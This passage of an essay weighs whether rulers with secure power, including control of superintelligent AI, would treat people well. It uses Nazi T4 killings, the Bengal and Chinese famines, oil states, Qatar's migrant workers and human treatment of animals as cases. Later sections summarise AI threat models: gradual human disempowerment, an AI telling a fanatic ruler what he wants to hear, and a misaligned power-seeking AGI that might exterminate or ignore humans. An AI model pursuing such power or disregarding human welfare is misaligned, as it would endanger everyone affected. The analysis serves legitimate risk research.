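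Men in white coats collected the patients by bus and often took them first to a transit hospital, so that relatives would lose track of them. At one of six killing centres, staff led them into a room that looked like a shower and gassed them with carbon monoxide. The doctors there spent most of their working day falsifying death certificates. They told one family that a man had died of appendicitis, although his appendix had been removed years before.

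In 1945 American troops found a ledger of the deaths in a locked filing cabinet at the killing centre in Hartheim, Austria. The ledger, which appears in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hartheim Register*, lists 35,224 people as "disinfected", meaning killed, in 1940. T4, the Nazi programme for killing disabled patients, counted 70,273 deaths in total, according to the museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*.

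Hitler stopped the central programme in August 1941, but hospital staff went on killing patients with overdoses, starvation and neglect. The memorial's *Decentralised »euthanasia«* puts these later deaths at about 90,000. Before the war, about 4% of patients in German asylums died each year. At the Eichberg asylum, the rate was 31% in 1941 and 50% in 1943, according to Comune di Modena's *Eutanasia selvaggia e Aktion 14 F 13*. Much depended on individual staff: one doctor, Emil Gelny, murdered several hundred people at the Gugging hospital near Vienna and a second hospital, using poison and a converted electroshock machine, according to ISTA (2021), a research institute now on the Gugging site. A separate programme killed more than 5,000 children. Including victims in occupied countries, the total is probably close to 300,000.

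### Savings, beds and doctrine

T4's officials also calculated that the killings saved more than 885 million marks, and converted the sum into quantities of food, including 4,781,339.72 kilograms of bread. Comune di Modena gives the 885 million marks as the saving per year, but that would be about 12,600 marks per patient per year. The figure is almost certainly a ten-year total, at roughly 3.50 marks per patient per day.

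The calculation shows that the officials cared about money, but they made it after the killings and may have been justifying a decision they had already taken. The saving of about 89 million marks a year was tiny compared with the cost of the war. Even so, saving 3.50 marks a day per patient could have been reason enough for someone who gave the patients' welfare no weight.

The demand for hospital beds explains more about when and where the killing happened. In the first months of the war, Nazi leaders in Pomerania and East Prussia, which expected to take in soldiers wounded in Poland, had about 3,000 patients killed. Philipp Bouhler, one of the two men Hitler put in charge of T4, told doctors that the programme would free hospital space. By the end of 1941, its officials had counted 93,521 "beds emptied". When Allied bombing grew heavier in 1943, local authorities turned asylums into emergency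 hospitals and sent the patients to institutions where staff killed most of them.

But other countries at war ran short of beds without gassing patients, and Hitler had wanted to kill patients before there were any wounded. In 1935 he told the head of the Nazi doctors' organisation that he would "solve" the problem of the asylums if war came. The lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had already published a book in 1920 in favour of killing people they considered "unworthy of life". *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination* recounts that they described such people as ballast.

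This doctrine reduced the weight w that a doctor gave to his patients' welfare, so that even small savings seemed enough to justify killing them. The talk of a "mercy death" went further by presenting the harm H as a benefit. Someone who sincerely believed that death benefited the patients could kill them without thinking he had done anything to them that needed an excuse.

Patients and prisoners who could work had some protection. From 1941, T4 doctors also selected concentration camp prisoners for gassing, mainly those unfit for labour. According to *»Concentration camp inmate euthanasia«*, these murders had almost stopped by the spring of 1943 because the camps needed workers. The murders resumed a year later, with prisoners whom the camps had worn out.

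### Fear for the race

Eugenicists claimed that disabled people endangered the nation's heredity. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler warned that if they had children while healthy families had fewer, "our race must rapidly deteriorate". A defender of the fear argument could therefore argue that T4, like Stalin's terror, was a response to an imagined threat.

The two fears are different, however. Stalin thought that former kulaks might help an invader overthrow him, whereas nobody, including Hitler, thought that patients with epilepsy could harm Hitler or weaken his hold on power. They endangered only his idea of what the German people should be. If that counts as fear, so does any worry about not getting what one wants, such as a conqueror's worry that he will not get the next valley. The fear argument would then be true of every oppressor, but it would give no basis for predicting what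 a secure one would do.

Military security would probably have removed part of the eugenicists' worry about disabled people, because some of them expected a less healthy nation to lose wars. The rest is better described as ideology. It would have remained, since a man who rules the whole world can still dislike the thought of disabled people being born in it.

Heredity is also a poor explanation of the killings. The government had already sterilised about 360,000 people by 1939. Neither sterilised patients nor old women with dementia could pass on a hereditary disease, but the assessors condemned some people in both groups.

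Even the case for sterilisation was weak. Many inherited conditions are recessive, meaning that they affect only people who get the gene from both parents, so healthy carriers have most of the copies. If the gene makes up a share q of all copies at that place in the genome, q² of births are affected. If no affected person ever has children, the share in the next generation is

q/(1 + q)

If nobody with a recessive condition that affects one birth in 10,000 had children, the frequency of the gene variant that causes it would fall from 1% to about 0.99% in one generation. Halving the number of cases would take about 41 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917. A dominant condition such as Huntington's disease would decline much faster, but preventing births would achieve that without killing anyone.

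### The bishop and the halt

The Nazi leaders did fear public opinion. Two of Hitler's associates testified after the war that as early as 1933 he had favoured killing incurable patients, but had recognised that the public would not accept it. This is why T4 used false certificates and front organisations. When the Protestant pastor Paul Gerhard Braune investigated the killings and sent Hitler a memorandum in July 1940, the police held him for three months. According to *Church representatives*, another account from the Berlin memorial, they then had to release him because a trial would have made the killings public.

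By then the killings were poorly hidden. Ash containing human hair fell on the town of Hadamar, where children shouted in the street that the buses were taking people to be gassed. In February 1941 a crowd that included Nazi Party members protested at Absberg in Franconia as officials removed the residents of a home for disabled people.

On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, told his congregation that he had reported the planned murders to the state prosecutor and had received no answer (*Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*). The penal code required anyone who knew of such a plan to report it. He also gave his listeners a selfish reason to object, which fits Hobbes's account of pity. In the passage in the Holocaust Museum's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities*, he warned that if the state could kill "unproductive" people,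 everyone would be in danger once they became old and frail.

An official in the Propaganda Ministry proposed hanging Bishop Galen. Joseph Goebbels, the minister, replied that the regime would then lose the support of Münster for the rest of the war, and perhaps that of all Westphalia. He preferred to deal with the churches after the war, and remarked that revenge was best enjoyed cold. The government left Galen alone but persecuted some ordinary priests who read out his sermon. On 24 August Hitler ordered the halt.

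Historians disagree about how much the sermon contributed to the halt. Richard J. Evans thinks that without the public reaction the programme would probably have continued beyond the 70,000 deaths Hitler had originally planned. Henry Friedlander credited general disquiet and the loss of secrecy, and gave the churches little credit. Michael Burleigh calls the belief that Galen influenced Hitler "wishful thinking". The programme had reached its target, and many of its staff were needed in the east after the invasion of the Soviet Union.

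The date of the halt does not show why Hitler ordered it, because the target was reached in the same month as Galen's sermon. But if Hitler stopped because he considered the work complete, it is odd that his officials then allowed 90,000 more deaths. The halt ended the most conspicuous part of the killing, the buses and the smoke. It did not apply to the killing of children, and *Euthanasia tactics*, an article on how perpetrators reduce outrage, points out that most people did not know about this exemption. Fear of publicity explains this pattern better than the target does, although the pattern does not show that Galen's sermon was decisive.

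The protests did not save most of the patients. T4 gassed about 3,500 people a month over twenty months. The decentralised killing that followed averaged about 2,000 deaths a month over forty-four months. The comparison is rough, since some hospitals were already starving patients before the halt, but it suggests the killing slowed by about two-fifths.

To the extent that protest slowed the killing, the patients were safer because their rulers were afraid, which is the opposite of what the fear argument implies. Goebbels wanted to postpone action against the bishop until victory had made the government secure, and a government that no longer cared about public opinion in Westphalia could also have resumed busing patients to their deaths. In the accounting, public anger was part of the cost C, and secure power would have removed it.

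A truly secure ruler would still have had the doctrine, which predated the practical motives for the killing. A defender can fairly reply that such a ruler would not have been at war, so he would have had no wounded soldiers to house and no bombed cities. If he were also rich, he would not have minded spending 3.50 marks a day on a patient.

### A weak people and an imaginary conspiracy

When T4 closed, many of its staff moved to occupied Poland to build and run the death camps of Bełżec, Sobibor and Treblinka. Franz Stangl, who had worked at Hartheim, commanded two of them. The same men gassed first disabled patients and then Jews, but the government gave different reasons for the two campaigns. Nazi films about asylums emphasized the expense of keeping patients alive, while propaganda about Jews portrayed them as a danger.

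The historian Jeffrey Herf, in *The Jewish Enemy* (2006), studied the Nazi government's wartime speeches, posters and instructions to newspapers. He found that they portrayed "international Jewry" as a single political power that controlled the governments in London, Moscow and Washington and had started the war in order to exterminate the Germans. Hitler had threatened in January 1939 that a world war would end in the annihilation of the Jews of Europe, and he and Goebbels later presented the murders as the fulfilment of that threat. The propaganda portrayed Germany as defending itself, but Jews made up less than 1% of the German population in 1933 and had no state or army.

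Herf thinks the Nazi leaders believed the story. If so, the Holocaust fits the first premise of the fear argument much better than T4 does, since the perpetrators of the Holocaust thought the Jews, who were in fact helpless, were about to destroy them. But no amount of real power could have reassured them, because the enemy existed only in their doctrine. Christopher Browning links the decision to murder all the Jews of Europe to the victories of 1941, when the Nazi leaders thought they were winning. Christian Gerlach dates it to December, after the United States had entered the war. Browning's dating counts against the view that persecution eases as a ruler grows more confident, while Gerlach's fits the fear argument better.

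The Jews also lacked the protection that the patients had briefly had, because the government's fear of the public could protect only people the public cared about. Patients had relatives in ordinary German families, and about half of the patients killed came from church-run asylums. In September 1941, six weeks after his sermon, von Galen wrote a letter endorsing Hitler's war against "Judeo-Bolshevism".

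### Fanaticism as a long-term risk

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) argues that beliefs like these could do even more damage if someone who held them controlled a superintelligence. It defines fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, all except Leopold's Congo and the First World War. It attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period, or 174 million, to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones.

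These numbers depend heavily on how one sorts the cases, as the authors acknowledge. They leave out accidental famines, and because they start in 1800, they exclude most deaths in the slave trades. Counting a death under a fanatical government as caused by fanaticism also assumes that a less fanatical government would not have fought the same war.

T4 fits the definition badly. The paper's claim that "without Manichean hatred, there is no motivation for mass harm" refers to hatred of a group seen as evil. The T4 doctors saw their patients as expensive, defective and better off dead, but not as evil. A doctrine can evidently lead people to kill on a large scale out of contempt, or even a kind of pity, without hatred.

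The paper's survey is more directly relevant to a secure ruler. People in six countries were asked whether humanity should create hell if it did not exist, so that evil people would suffer for ever. Of the 1,084 respondents included in the results, 11 to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed, and also said in separate answers that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain for ever and that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25% gave all three answers. Such a punishment could not make anyone safer than imprisoning the victims would, so this is a wish to hurt people that security would not remove.

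These survey results are easy to overstate. The analysis excluded about two-thirds of the 3,082 people surveyed, and the samples were not representative. People also say things in online questionnaires that they would never do, although a ruler with a superintelligence would only have to give the order.

A commenter on the essay objected that imbalances of power had done more harm than fanaticism. The early Mongol Empire tolerated other religions but killed on an enormous scale simply to conquer, and European colonists would have taken the Americas for material reasons alone. The commenter wrote that eliminating fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The reply was that great imbalances can bring peace, as when the United States dominated the world between about 1990 and 2015, and that the values of whoever holds power matter most.

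That example is weak because the period includes the Rwandan genocide, and because American leaders still had to face voters at home and nuclear powers abroad. The commenter's final point is harder to answer. Values can change, so people who rely on a powerful agent's benevolence need some way to influence it if it stops being benevolent, which means they need some power themselves.

T4 supports both sides. Patients everywhere had always been at the mercy of their doctors, but doctors had not gassed them by the thousand before, so helplessness alone cannot explain the killings. Eugenic ideas were also widespread. Canada, Denmark, Switzerland and the United States passed compulsory sterilisation laws but did not set up gas chambers. In Germany, a dictator backed the doctrine. When the judge Lothar Kreyssig protested that no law authorised the killings, the justice minister told him that a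 man who did not accept Hitler's will as a source of law could not remain a judge, and dismissed him.

### Whether reflection would wear the doctrine away

Herd could accept all this and still be hopeful. The Nazis held power for only twelve years, and were at war for nearly six of them. On his view in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a ruler with centuries to think and an honest machine to consult might recognize that his doctrine was false. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* takes a similar view. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want after learning more and thinking longer. It argues that the traits that make a dictator probably don't make a person so bad at reflection that the result would be worse than extrapolating the wishes of a random non-human mammal. A ruler could meet this low standard and still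 be dreadful.

Althaus and his co-authors doubt that fanatics would reflect in the required way. A person who believes that God has revealed the truth does not want to revise his beliefs, and the better self he imagines may be a more devout one. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has ordered thousands of executions. To change his mind, an AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that served his wishes might spare him that and arrange the world to fit his beliefs.

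An honest AI could correct the factual part of a doctrine. It could show a eugenicist Punnett's calculations, or tell an antisemite that there is no conspiracy. If the antisemite believed it, he would lose his fear, and Herd would be right about him. But someone can know all the facts about a group of people and still judge that their lives are not worth living.

Werner Catel, a paediatrician, took part in the killing of disabled children. A denazification board cleared him after the war, and he became head of paediatrics at Kiel University. He retired early when his past came out, but he continued to argue for killing disabled children. He had a reputation to defend, as any ruler who had committed crimes would, and no superintelligence to argue with him. But he also had decades of peace and safety in which to reconsider, in a country that had officially rejected the doctrine.

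## Famines and oil states: rulers who did not depend on the people they ruled

A famine can kill millions of people without anyone thinking, as Catel did of some children, that they are better off dead. It is enough for those in charge to have another use for the food, the ships or the money, and to give little weight to the people who will go without.

### Bengal, 1943

The famine of 1943–44 killed more than two million of Bengal's roughly sixty million people, according to Ó Gráda's *The Ripple that Drowns?* (2007). Other estimates range from 800,000 to 3.8 million. Many of the victims died of malaria, and people kept dying well into 1944, after a record rice harvest.

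Bengal was then a province of British India, and the war with Japan had almost reached it. Japanese forces took Rangoon in March 1942, which cut off rice imports from Burma. Officials who expected an invasion removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. Fishermen and boatmen lost their living, and moving rice became more expensive. In October a cyclone devastated the district of Midnapur, and the authorities suppressed the full details until January because the information might have helped the Japanese. In December officials requisitioned rice in and around Calcutta, where up to a million people worked in war industries. A month later the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told the head of Bengal's government to send more rice to Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short" (Ó Gráda 2010, *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*).

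Historians still dispute how much food Bengal had. The economist Amartya Sen argued that there was nearly enough, but that rural labourers could not afford it. War spending raised the incomes of city workers, who bid up the price of rice, and panic and speculation drove it higher. British officials also blamed hoarding. Ó Gráda thinks the shortage was real. In the summer of 1943, about 100,000 committees searched the province for hidden rice and found only about 100,000 tons in large hoards, and a later search of Calcutta found almost none. But the districts that lost the largest share of their harvest were not the ones where the most people died, which fits Sen's explanation better.

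On either account, the government could have saved many people by importing grain. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, asked the war cabinet in London for ships on 31 July 1943. The cabinet offered at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, and in September it refused to divert ships before the next Indian harvest. At Bengal's usual ration of about a pound of rice a day, 150,000 tons of grain would have fed some 900,000 people for a year. Amery wrote in his diary that Winston Churchill might be right to consider starving Bengalis, who were underfed anyway, less important than starving Greeks "from the war point of view".

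Britain was afraid of Japan, but it did not fear the people who starved in Bengal. A defender of the fear argument can point out that a secure government would have had no reason to burn boats or hoard ships, and Ó Gráda agrees that Bengal could have coped with the shortfall in peacetime. The British fed Calcutta's munitions workers because the war depended on them, and fishermen were less useful. In the accounting at the beginning, the ships were worth something to the government (G), and the fishermen's welfare had a very low weight (w).

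### Sen's argument about elections and newspapers

In *Public Action to Remedy Hunger* (1991), Sen argued that governments let famines happen when voters and newspapers cannot punish them for it, because then only the public suffers. A free press also warns the government early by reporting the first cases of starvation in remote places. Sen knew of hardly any famine in an independent democracy with an uncensored press. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he made the stronger claim that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

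Preventing a famine is usually cheap. Sen estimated that if a tenth of the population were at risk, their normal earnings would be only about 3% of national income, so a government could replace all the income they had lost for about that amount. Indian governments have often replaced lost income by offering people work for cash, which lets traders bring in the food. Sen credited such programmes with averting famines in Maharashtra in 1973, West Bengal in 1979 and Gujarat in 1987. A government therefore seldom saves much by letting people starve, and a ruler who cared about them even slightly would probably act without the pressure of an election.

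cousin_it's claim that India's famines stopped at independence gets the timing wrong. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, finds that mass deaths from famine became rare from about 1915, more than thirty years before independence. Railways had made it cheaper to move grain, doctors had learned to control epidemics, and officials had better statistics and more practice at relief. In 1907–08, for example, colonial officials dealt effectively with a widespread crop failure.

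Roy argues that colonialism cannot have caused the famines, because they declined while colonial rule continued. This test is too strict, since a famine can have several causes and removing any one of them may be enough to prevent it. The colonial government had learned how to prevent famines by 1915, but it still let one happen in 1943, when it had other priorities. Independence may therefore explain why the 1943 famine was not repeated, although it cannot explain the earlier decline.

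The record after independence is also more mixed than cousin_it suggests. Crops failed in the state of Bihar in 1966–67, and *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argues that a famine by Sen's own definition followed. Roy calls the conditions famine-like but says that few people starved. Most victims of the Bengal famine had lived in what is now Bangladesh, which became independent in 1971 and had another famine in 1974. The government counted 27,000 deaths, but one independent estimate is 1.5 million. Bangladesh had a fragile elected government at the time, so independence and an election were not enough by themselves to prevent famine.

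Voters also punish some kinds of neglect much more than others. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen compared death rates in India and China in normal years. India's was 12 per thousand and China's was 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year, which every eight years added up to more deaths than China's famine had caused. Chronic hunger rarely made headlines, and Indian governments rarely lost office over it. Publicity had similarly protected German patients mainly from killings that people could see.

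### China, 1959–61

Herd estimates that under past dictatorships, famines caused by mismanagement killed more people than malice did "by an order of magnitude or more", depending on how one counts deaths that the ruler did not want but was willing to accept. His examples include a Soviet party chief who promised to triple meat production, slaughtered so much livestock that output collapsed, and killed himself in disgrace.

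China's famine is the most important case for this claim because it was the largest on record. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly, and moved the peasants into huge communes. Ó Gráda considers a toll of 25 million as plausible as one of 15 million, and others have put it at 30 million or more. Bad weather and extreme poverty contributed, but Ó Gráda holds the leadership responsible for many millions of the deaths. Herd's ratio holds easily if we compare these deaths with the Great Terror's 740,000 death sentences. If we also count the roughly six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust as deaths from malice, 15 to 30 million famine deaths are only about two to four and a half times as many.

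The ratio also depends on counting the whole famine as mismanagement. At first the leaders were misinformed. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and Sen notes that as the famine neared its peak, the government believed it had 100 million tons more grain than it did. But in July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign at a party conference in Lushan. Mao treated this as an attack on his leadership and dismissed him. The government went on exporting grain, imported little until 1961, and denied that there was a famine, which ruled out foreign aid.

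Official death rates roughly show how many people died after that warning. The rate was 12.0 per thousand in 1958, 14.6 in 1959, 25.4 in 1960 and 14.2 in 1961. Compared with 1958, nearly three-quarters of the extra deaths came in 1960. The official figures miss many deaths, but the timing suggests that ignorance alone cannot explain most of them. In 1959 the grain harvest fell by 15%, but the state raised the amount allocated to the cities by 14%, and the amount left in the countryside fell by 23%.

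These deaths fit a category that Herd mentions in passing, deaths that a ruler does not want but will accept. There was also some malice. The historian Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), estimates that at least 2.5 million of the victims died by torture, beating or summary killing. He puts the total at 45 million or more, so even by his figures, deliberate killing accounts for a small part of the deaths.

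Fear did a great deal of harm in China, though not fear of starving peasants. Officials lied because they feared their superiors, and Mao punished a critic he saw as a rival. A secure ruler with an honest adviser might have stopped the Great Leap in 1959, and might not have needed to export grain. Herd is probably right that such a ruler would not repeat the Great Leap, provided he asked for bad news and cared about it.

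### Whose support a ruler has to buy

In the same essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd writes that rulers have historically treated their subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out a theory of this in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the people with some say in choosing a leader the *selectorate*, and those whose support the leader needs to stay in power the *winning coalition*. The coalition may be half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred officers, relatives and party bosses in a dictatorship.

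A leader can reward his coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as clinics, that benefit everybody. Suppose he rules a million people and has 100 million dollars a year to spend. A network of clinics would cost 50 million and be worth 200 dollars a year to each person, or 200 million in total, four times its cost. The selectorate, the people who have some say in choosing the leader, has 500,000 members.

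| | Coalition of 1,000 | Coalition of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each supporter's share of 50 million dollars in cash | 50,000 dollars | 167 dollars |
| Value of the clinics to each supporter | 200 dollars | 200 dollars |
| What supporters prefer | Cash | Clinics |
| A supporter's chance of a place in a rival's coalition | 0.2% | 60% |

The leader builds the clinics only if his coalition has more than 250,000 members. Below that number, cash buys more support, even though the clinics would do far more good. He can make this choice without anyone in the small coalition disliking the other 999,000 people.

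The last row shows why leaders with small coalitions can also keep more for themselves. A rival could promise 1,000 supporters 100,000 dollars each. But he can choose any 1,000 members of the selectorate, so the offer is worth only about 200 dollars on average to a current supporter. The leader can keep everyone loyal by paying each supporter slightly more than that, about 200,000 dollars in all, and spend the rest on himself. A rival who promised clinics would not be believable, because he would have no reason to build them once in power.

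Bueno de Mesquita has applied the theory to Leopold II, who needed broad support in Belgium and hardly any in the Congo. The wider statistical evidence is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the published results disappear after a proper adjustment for democracy, and Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied with new tests that they said supported the theory. The effect of coalition size is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between democracies and dictatorships.

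If the theory is even roughly right, rulers build clinics because they fear losing office. A ruler with an obedient AI and an army of machines would need no human coalition, so he could spend the whole 100 million as he liked. He would not necessarily neglect his subjects, but under the theory only his own wishes would stop him.

### Equatorial Guinea's oil

Oil lets a government earn a large income without taxing its people or employing many of them. Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, began large-scale production in the 1990s under President Teodoro Obiang, who had overthrown his uncle in 1979. Foreign companies pumped the oil offshore. Human Rights Watch reported in *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017) that the government had received about 45 billion dollars from oil between 2000 and 2013. In 2008 and 2011, the only years with available figures, it spent just 2 to 3% of its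 budget on health and education and about 80% on large construction projects. Many of the contracts went to companies that officials partly owned. Under the theory, much of this construction money would count as private rewards, even though it was officially spent on public works.

Equatorial Guinea's income per head has fallen far since the boom, but at around 7,000 dollars a year it is still more than twice that of Bangladesh. Yet recent United Nations estimates suggest that about 70 of every 1,000 children in Equatorial Guinea die before the age of five, compared with about 30 in Bangladesh. Equatorial Guinea's life expectancy is about 64 years.

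Obiang has not been secure. In 2004 a group of foreign mercenaries planned to overthrow him, and he has jailed and tortured opponents, so his rule does not show what a ruler without fear would do. His neglect of clinics and schools is still evidence of how a ruler treats people he does not fear. He spent money to protect himself from soldiers and exiles, but sick children were no danger to him, and he neglected them even though treating them would have cost a small part of the oil money.

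### Qatar's citizens and its workers

The small Gulf monarchies complicate this picture because they are generous to their citizens. Only about one in nine of Qatar's roughly three million residents is a citizen. Citizens pay no income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and can usually find a comfortable government job. The emir does not need their taxes and could hire foreigners to do almost all of their work. He doesn't need their votes either, since a 2024 referendum ended elections to the advisory council after only one had been held.

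Qatar is the best evidence in this section for the fear argument. Its ruler is rich and depends very little on his citizens' labour, yet he has chosen to look after them, and his government is far less brutal to them than Obiang's is to Equatorial Guineans. Qatar has also been rich enough for long enough to show that this generosity lasts. It has perhaps 350,000 citizens, so it can afford to provide for them, and Herd expects that a ruler with superintelligent machines would likewise have the resources to be kind.

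Gulf rulers still have some reason to fear their citizens, however, and they have paid them more when that fear grew. As the Arab uprisings spread in 2011, Qatar raised the pay of citizens in civilian government jobs by 60% and gave military officers larger increases. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending. Fear of a revolt explains these measures better than goodwill does.

Oman's history supports both explanations. In 1970 it had three modern schools, and Sultan Said bin Taimur was fighting rebels in the southern region of Dhofar. His son Qaboos overthrew him that year, with British help, and used oil money to build schools, clinics and roads, partly to win over the rebels. Progress was uneven at first. In *Public Action to Remedy Hunger*, Sen listed Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates among the ten developing countries that had done most to reduce child mortality between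 1960 and 1985, and cited Oman as a country that had grown rich without achieving as much. But Qaboos continued to invest for decades, and in 2010 the United Nations Development Programme named Oman the country that had improved most in human development since 1970. Fear of the rebels may have started the spending, but it does not explain why so much of it continued after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s.

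Qatar treats its foreign workers very differently. They make up about 95% of the workforce, and in 2021 the government set their minimum wage at 1,000 riyals a month, about 275 dollars, plus food and housing or an allowance for them. They cannot form trade unions, and very few can become citizens. Reforms in 2020 allowed them to change jobs without their employer's permission, but an employer can still retaliate by cancelling a worker's residence permit. Many have worked outdoors in dangerous heat. In a 2019 study in *Cardiology*, Pradhan and colleagues estimated that better protection from heat could have prevented as many as 200 of 571 deaths from heart disease among Nepali workers in Qatar between 2009 and 2017.

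Giving two million of these workers another 100 dollars a month would cost 2.4 billion dollars a year, only about 1% of Qatar's national income. The government could pay for this itself but does not, which suggests that the emir is generous only to people he regards as part of his own group.

In terms of selectorate theory, the workers have so little influence because they are outside the selectorate. Qatar would stop functioning if they all left, but dependence protects people only to the extent that they can withhold what the ruler needs. The workers can do this only if they act together, because the state can deport a worker who strikes and recruit another from Nepal or Bangladesh.

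The economist Glen Weyl has defended the Gulf system by arguing that it reduces global inequality more than the policies of richer democracies do, because it admits so many poor workers and they send so much money home. Most workers do choose to come, and many earn several times what they could at home. But they benefit because Qatar wants their labour. If machines did the building and cleaning, these workers would have nothing to sell to rulers who are indifferent to them.

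### States that no longer need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends this reasoning to AI by comparing future AI to oil. Economists speak of a "resource curse" when a country's natural wealth leaves its people worse off. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies have invested in people because they needed productive workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does all the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears, along with people's bargaining power. Drago and Laine want to spread the technology widely and strengthen democratic institutions before this happens, so their position is closer to cousin_it's than to Herd's.

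Tax revenue gives a rough measure of how much governments still depend on workers. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about half of it comes from personal income tax and social security contributions. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post on research directions, predicts that automation would shift taxes away from income and make many states resemble oil states. These states need not become like Equatorial Guinea, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has saved much of the money in a public fund.

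Researchers also disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the ruler controls the revenue, and a country where many people own a share of the AI might avoid it.

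Pensions also count against Drago and Laine's argument. Democracies spend enormous sums on retired people because retirees vote and their families care about them. Citizens who lost their jobs to AI could vote for an income in the same way. But votes matter only if leaders who lose elections give up power, and they have usually had to because soldiers and officials would otherwise have stopped obeying them. An army of obedient machines would remove that check too.

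Automation may also be slower than the essays suggest. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses a barrier to automation: tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and never write down. A slow transition would give workers more time to use their leverage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need human work, attention and consent. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money, and its competitors have to do the same. A government then relies on those companies for revenue and uses AI to administer and police the country. Each decision is sensible for whoever makes it, but together they leave people with steadily less influence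 over the institutions they depend on. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, even if AI never advances suddenly or becomes openly hostile.

This scenario is harder for Herd's argument than a single ruler is, because he relies on somebody in charge who can decide to be generous. If nobody is in charge, and every company or state that spends money on people it doesn't need loses out to its competitors, widespread goodwill may change very little.

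*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one possible route in more detail, with AI displacing workers until they cannot afford basic necessities. This resembles Sen's account of Bengal, where labourers starved because they could no longer afford food. Cash payments could prevent such starvation, as they have in India. If AI made the economy much richer, these payments would take up a smaller share of income, but someone would still have to be willing to make them.

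A 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose their influence. The objection has some force, because mass unemployment would give people a reason to strike, riot or vote for limits on AI long before they were powerless. Whether they succeeded would depend on how much the state still needed them. No country has yet automated enough of its work to test this. Gulf states have come closest to doing without their own citizens' labour, but they rely on millions of foreign workers instead.

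## How humans treat animals they do not fear

Human power over other animals is the largest existing case of secure power. People who keep hens need not worry that the hens will strike, rebel or find allies. The hens also cannot refuse to be kept, whereas a Nepali labourer can at least decide not to go to Qatar. As Hume pointed out, only compassion limits how people use this power.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

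Kiel Brennan-Marquez finds this record reassuring in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, a 2023 essay contest entry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do, and it is misaligned if its goals differ from its makers'. Brennan-Marquez describes three common patterns of coexistence between strong and weak species in which the strong neither exterminate nor subjugate the weak.

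Some relationships between humans and animals are mutualistic, meaning both sides gain. People could probably wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. In other cases, people avoid animals because fighting them would be worse than keeping away. Swimmers get out of the water when they see jellyfish, but they don't try to rid the sea of them. The most common pattern is indifference. Most people never think about plankton, for example.

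Brennan-Marquez concedes that indifference can be deadly. People bore no ill will towards many of the rainforest species they have harmed, and an AGI that wanted to make the Earth a perfect sphere for some experiment might destroy humanity just as casually. But such disasters are a small share of relationships between species, and Brennan-Marquez sees no reason why humans and AGI should be an exception. Greater capability would make it easier for an AGI to exterminate people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them.

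The share of all species that a powerful species harms is a weak basis for estimating the odds for a particular species. Suppose a powerful species shares its world with 1,000 others. It wants nothing from 950 of them or from the places where they live, so it leaves them alone. The remaining 50 are useful to it or in its way, and it exterminates or confines 20 of these. That is only 2% of all the species, but 40% of those that are useful or in the way. Humans would be among the 50 if an AGI had any use for their land and energy, or any reason to think they might build a rival to it.

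More species also get in the way as the strong species expands its reach. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that about a million species were threatened with extinction, far more than people could have endangered ten thousand years ago. And the essay's case for avoidance relies partly on the risk of retaliation, since even a small group can hurt whoever tries to destroy it. An agent with secure power doesn't have to worry about that.

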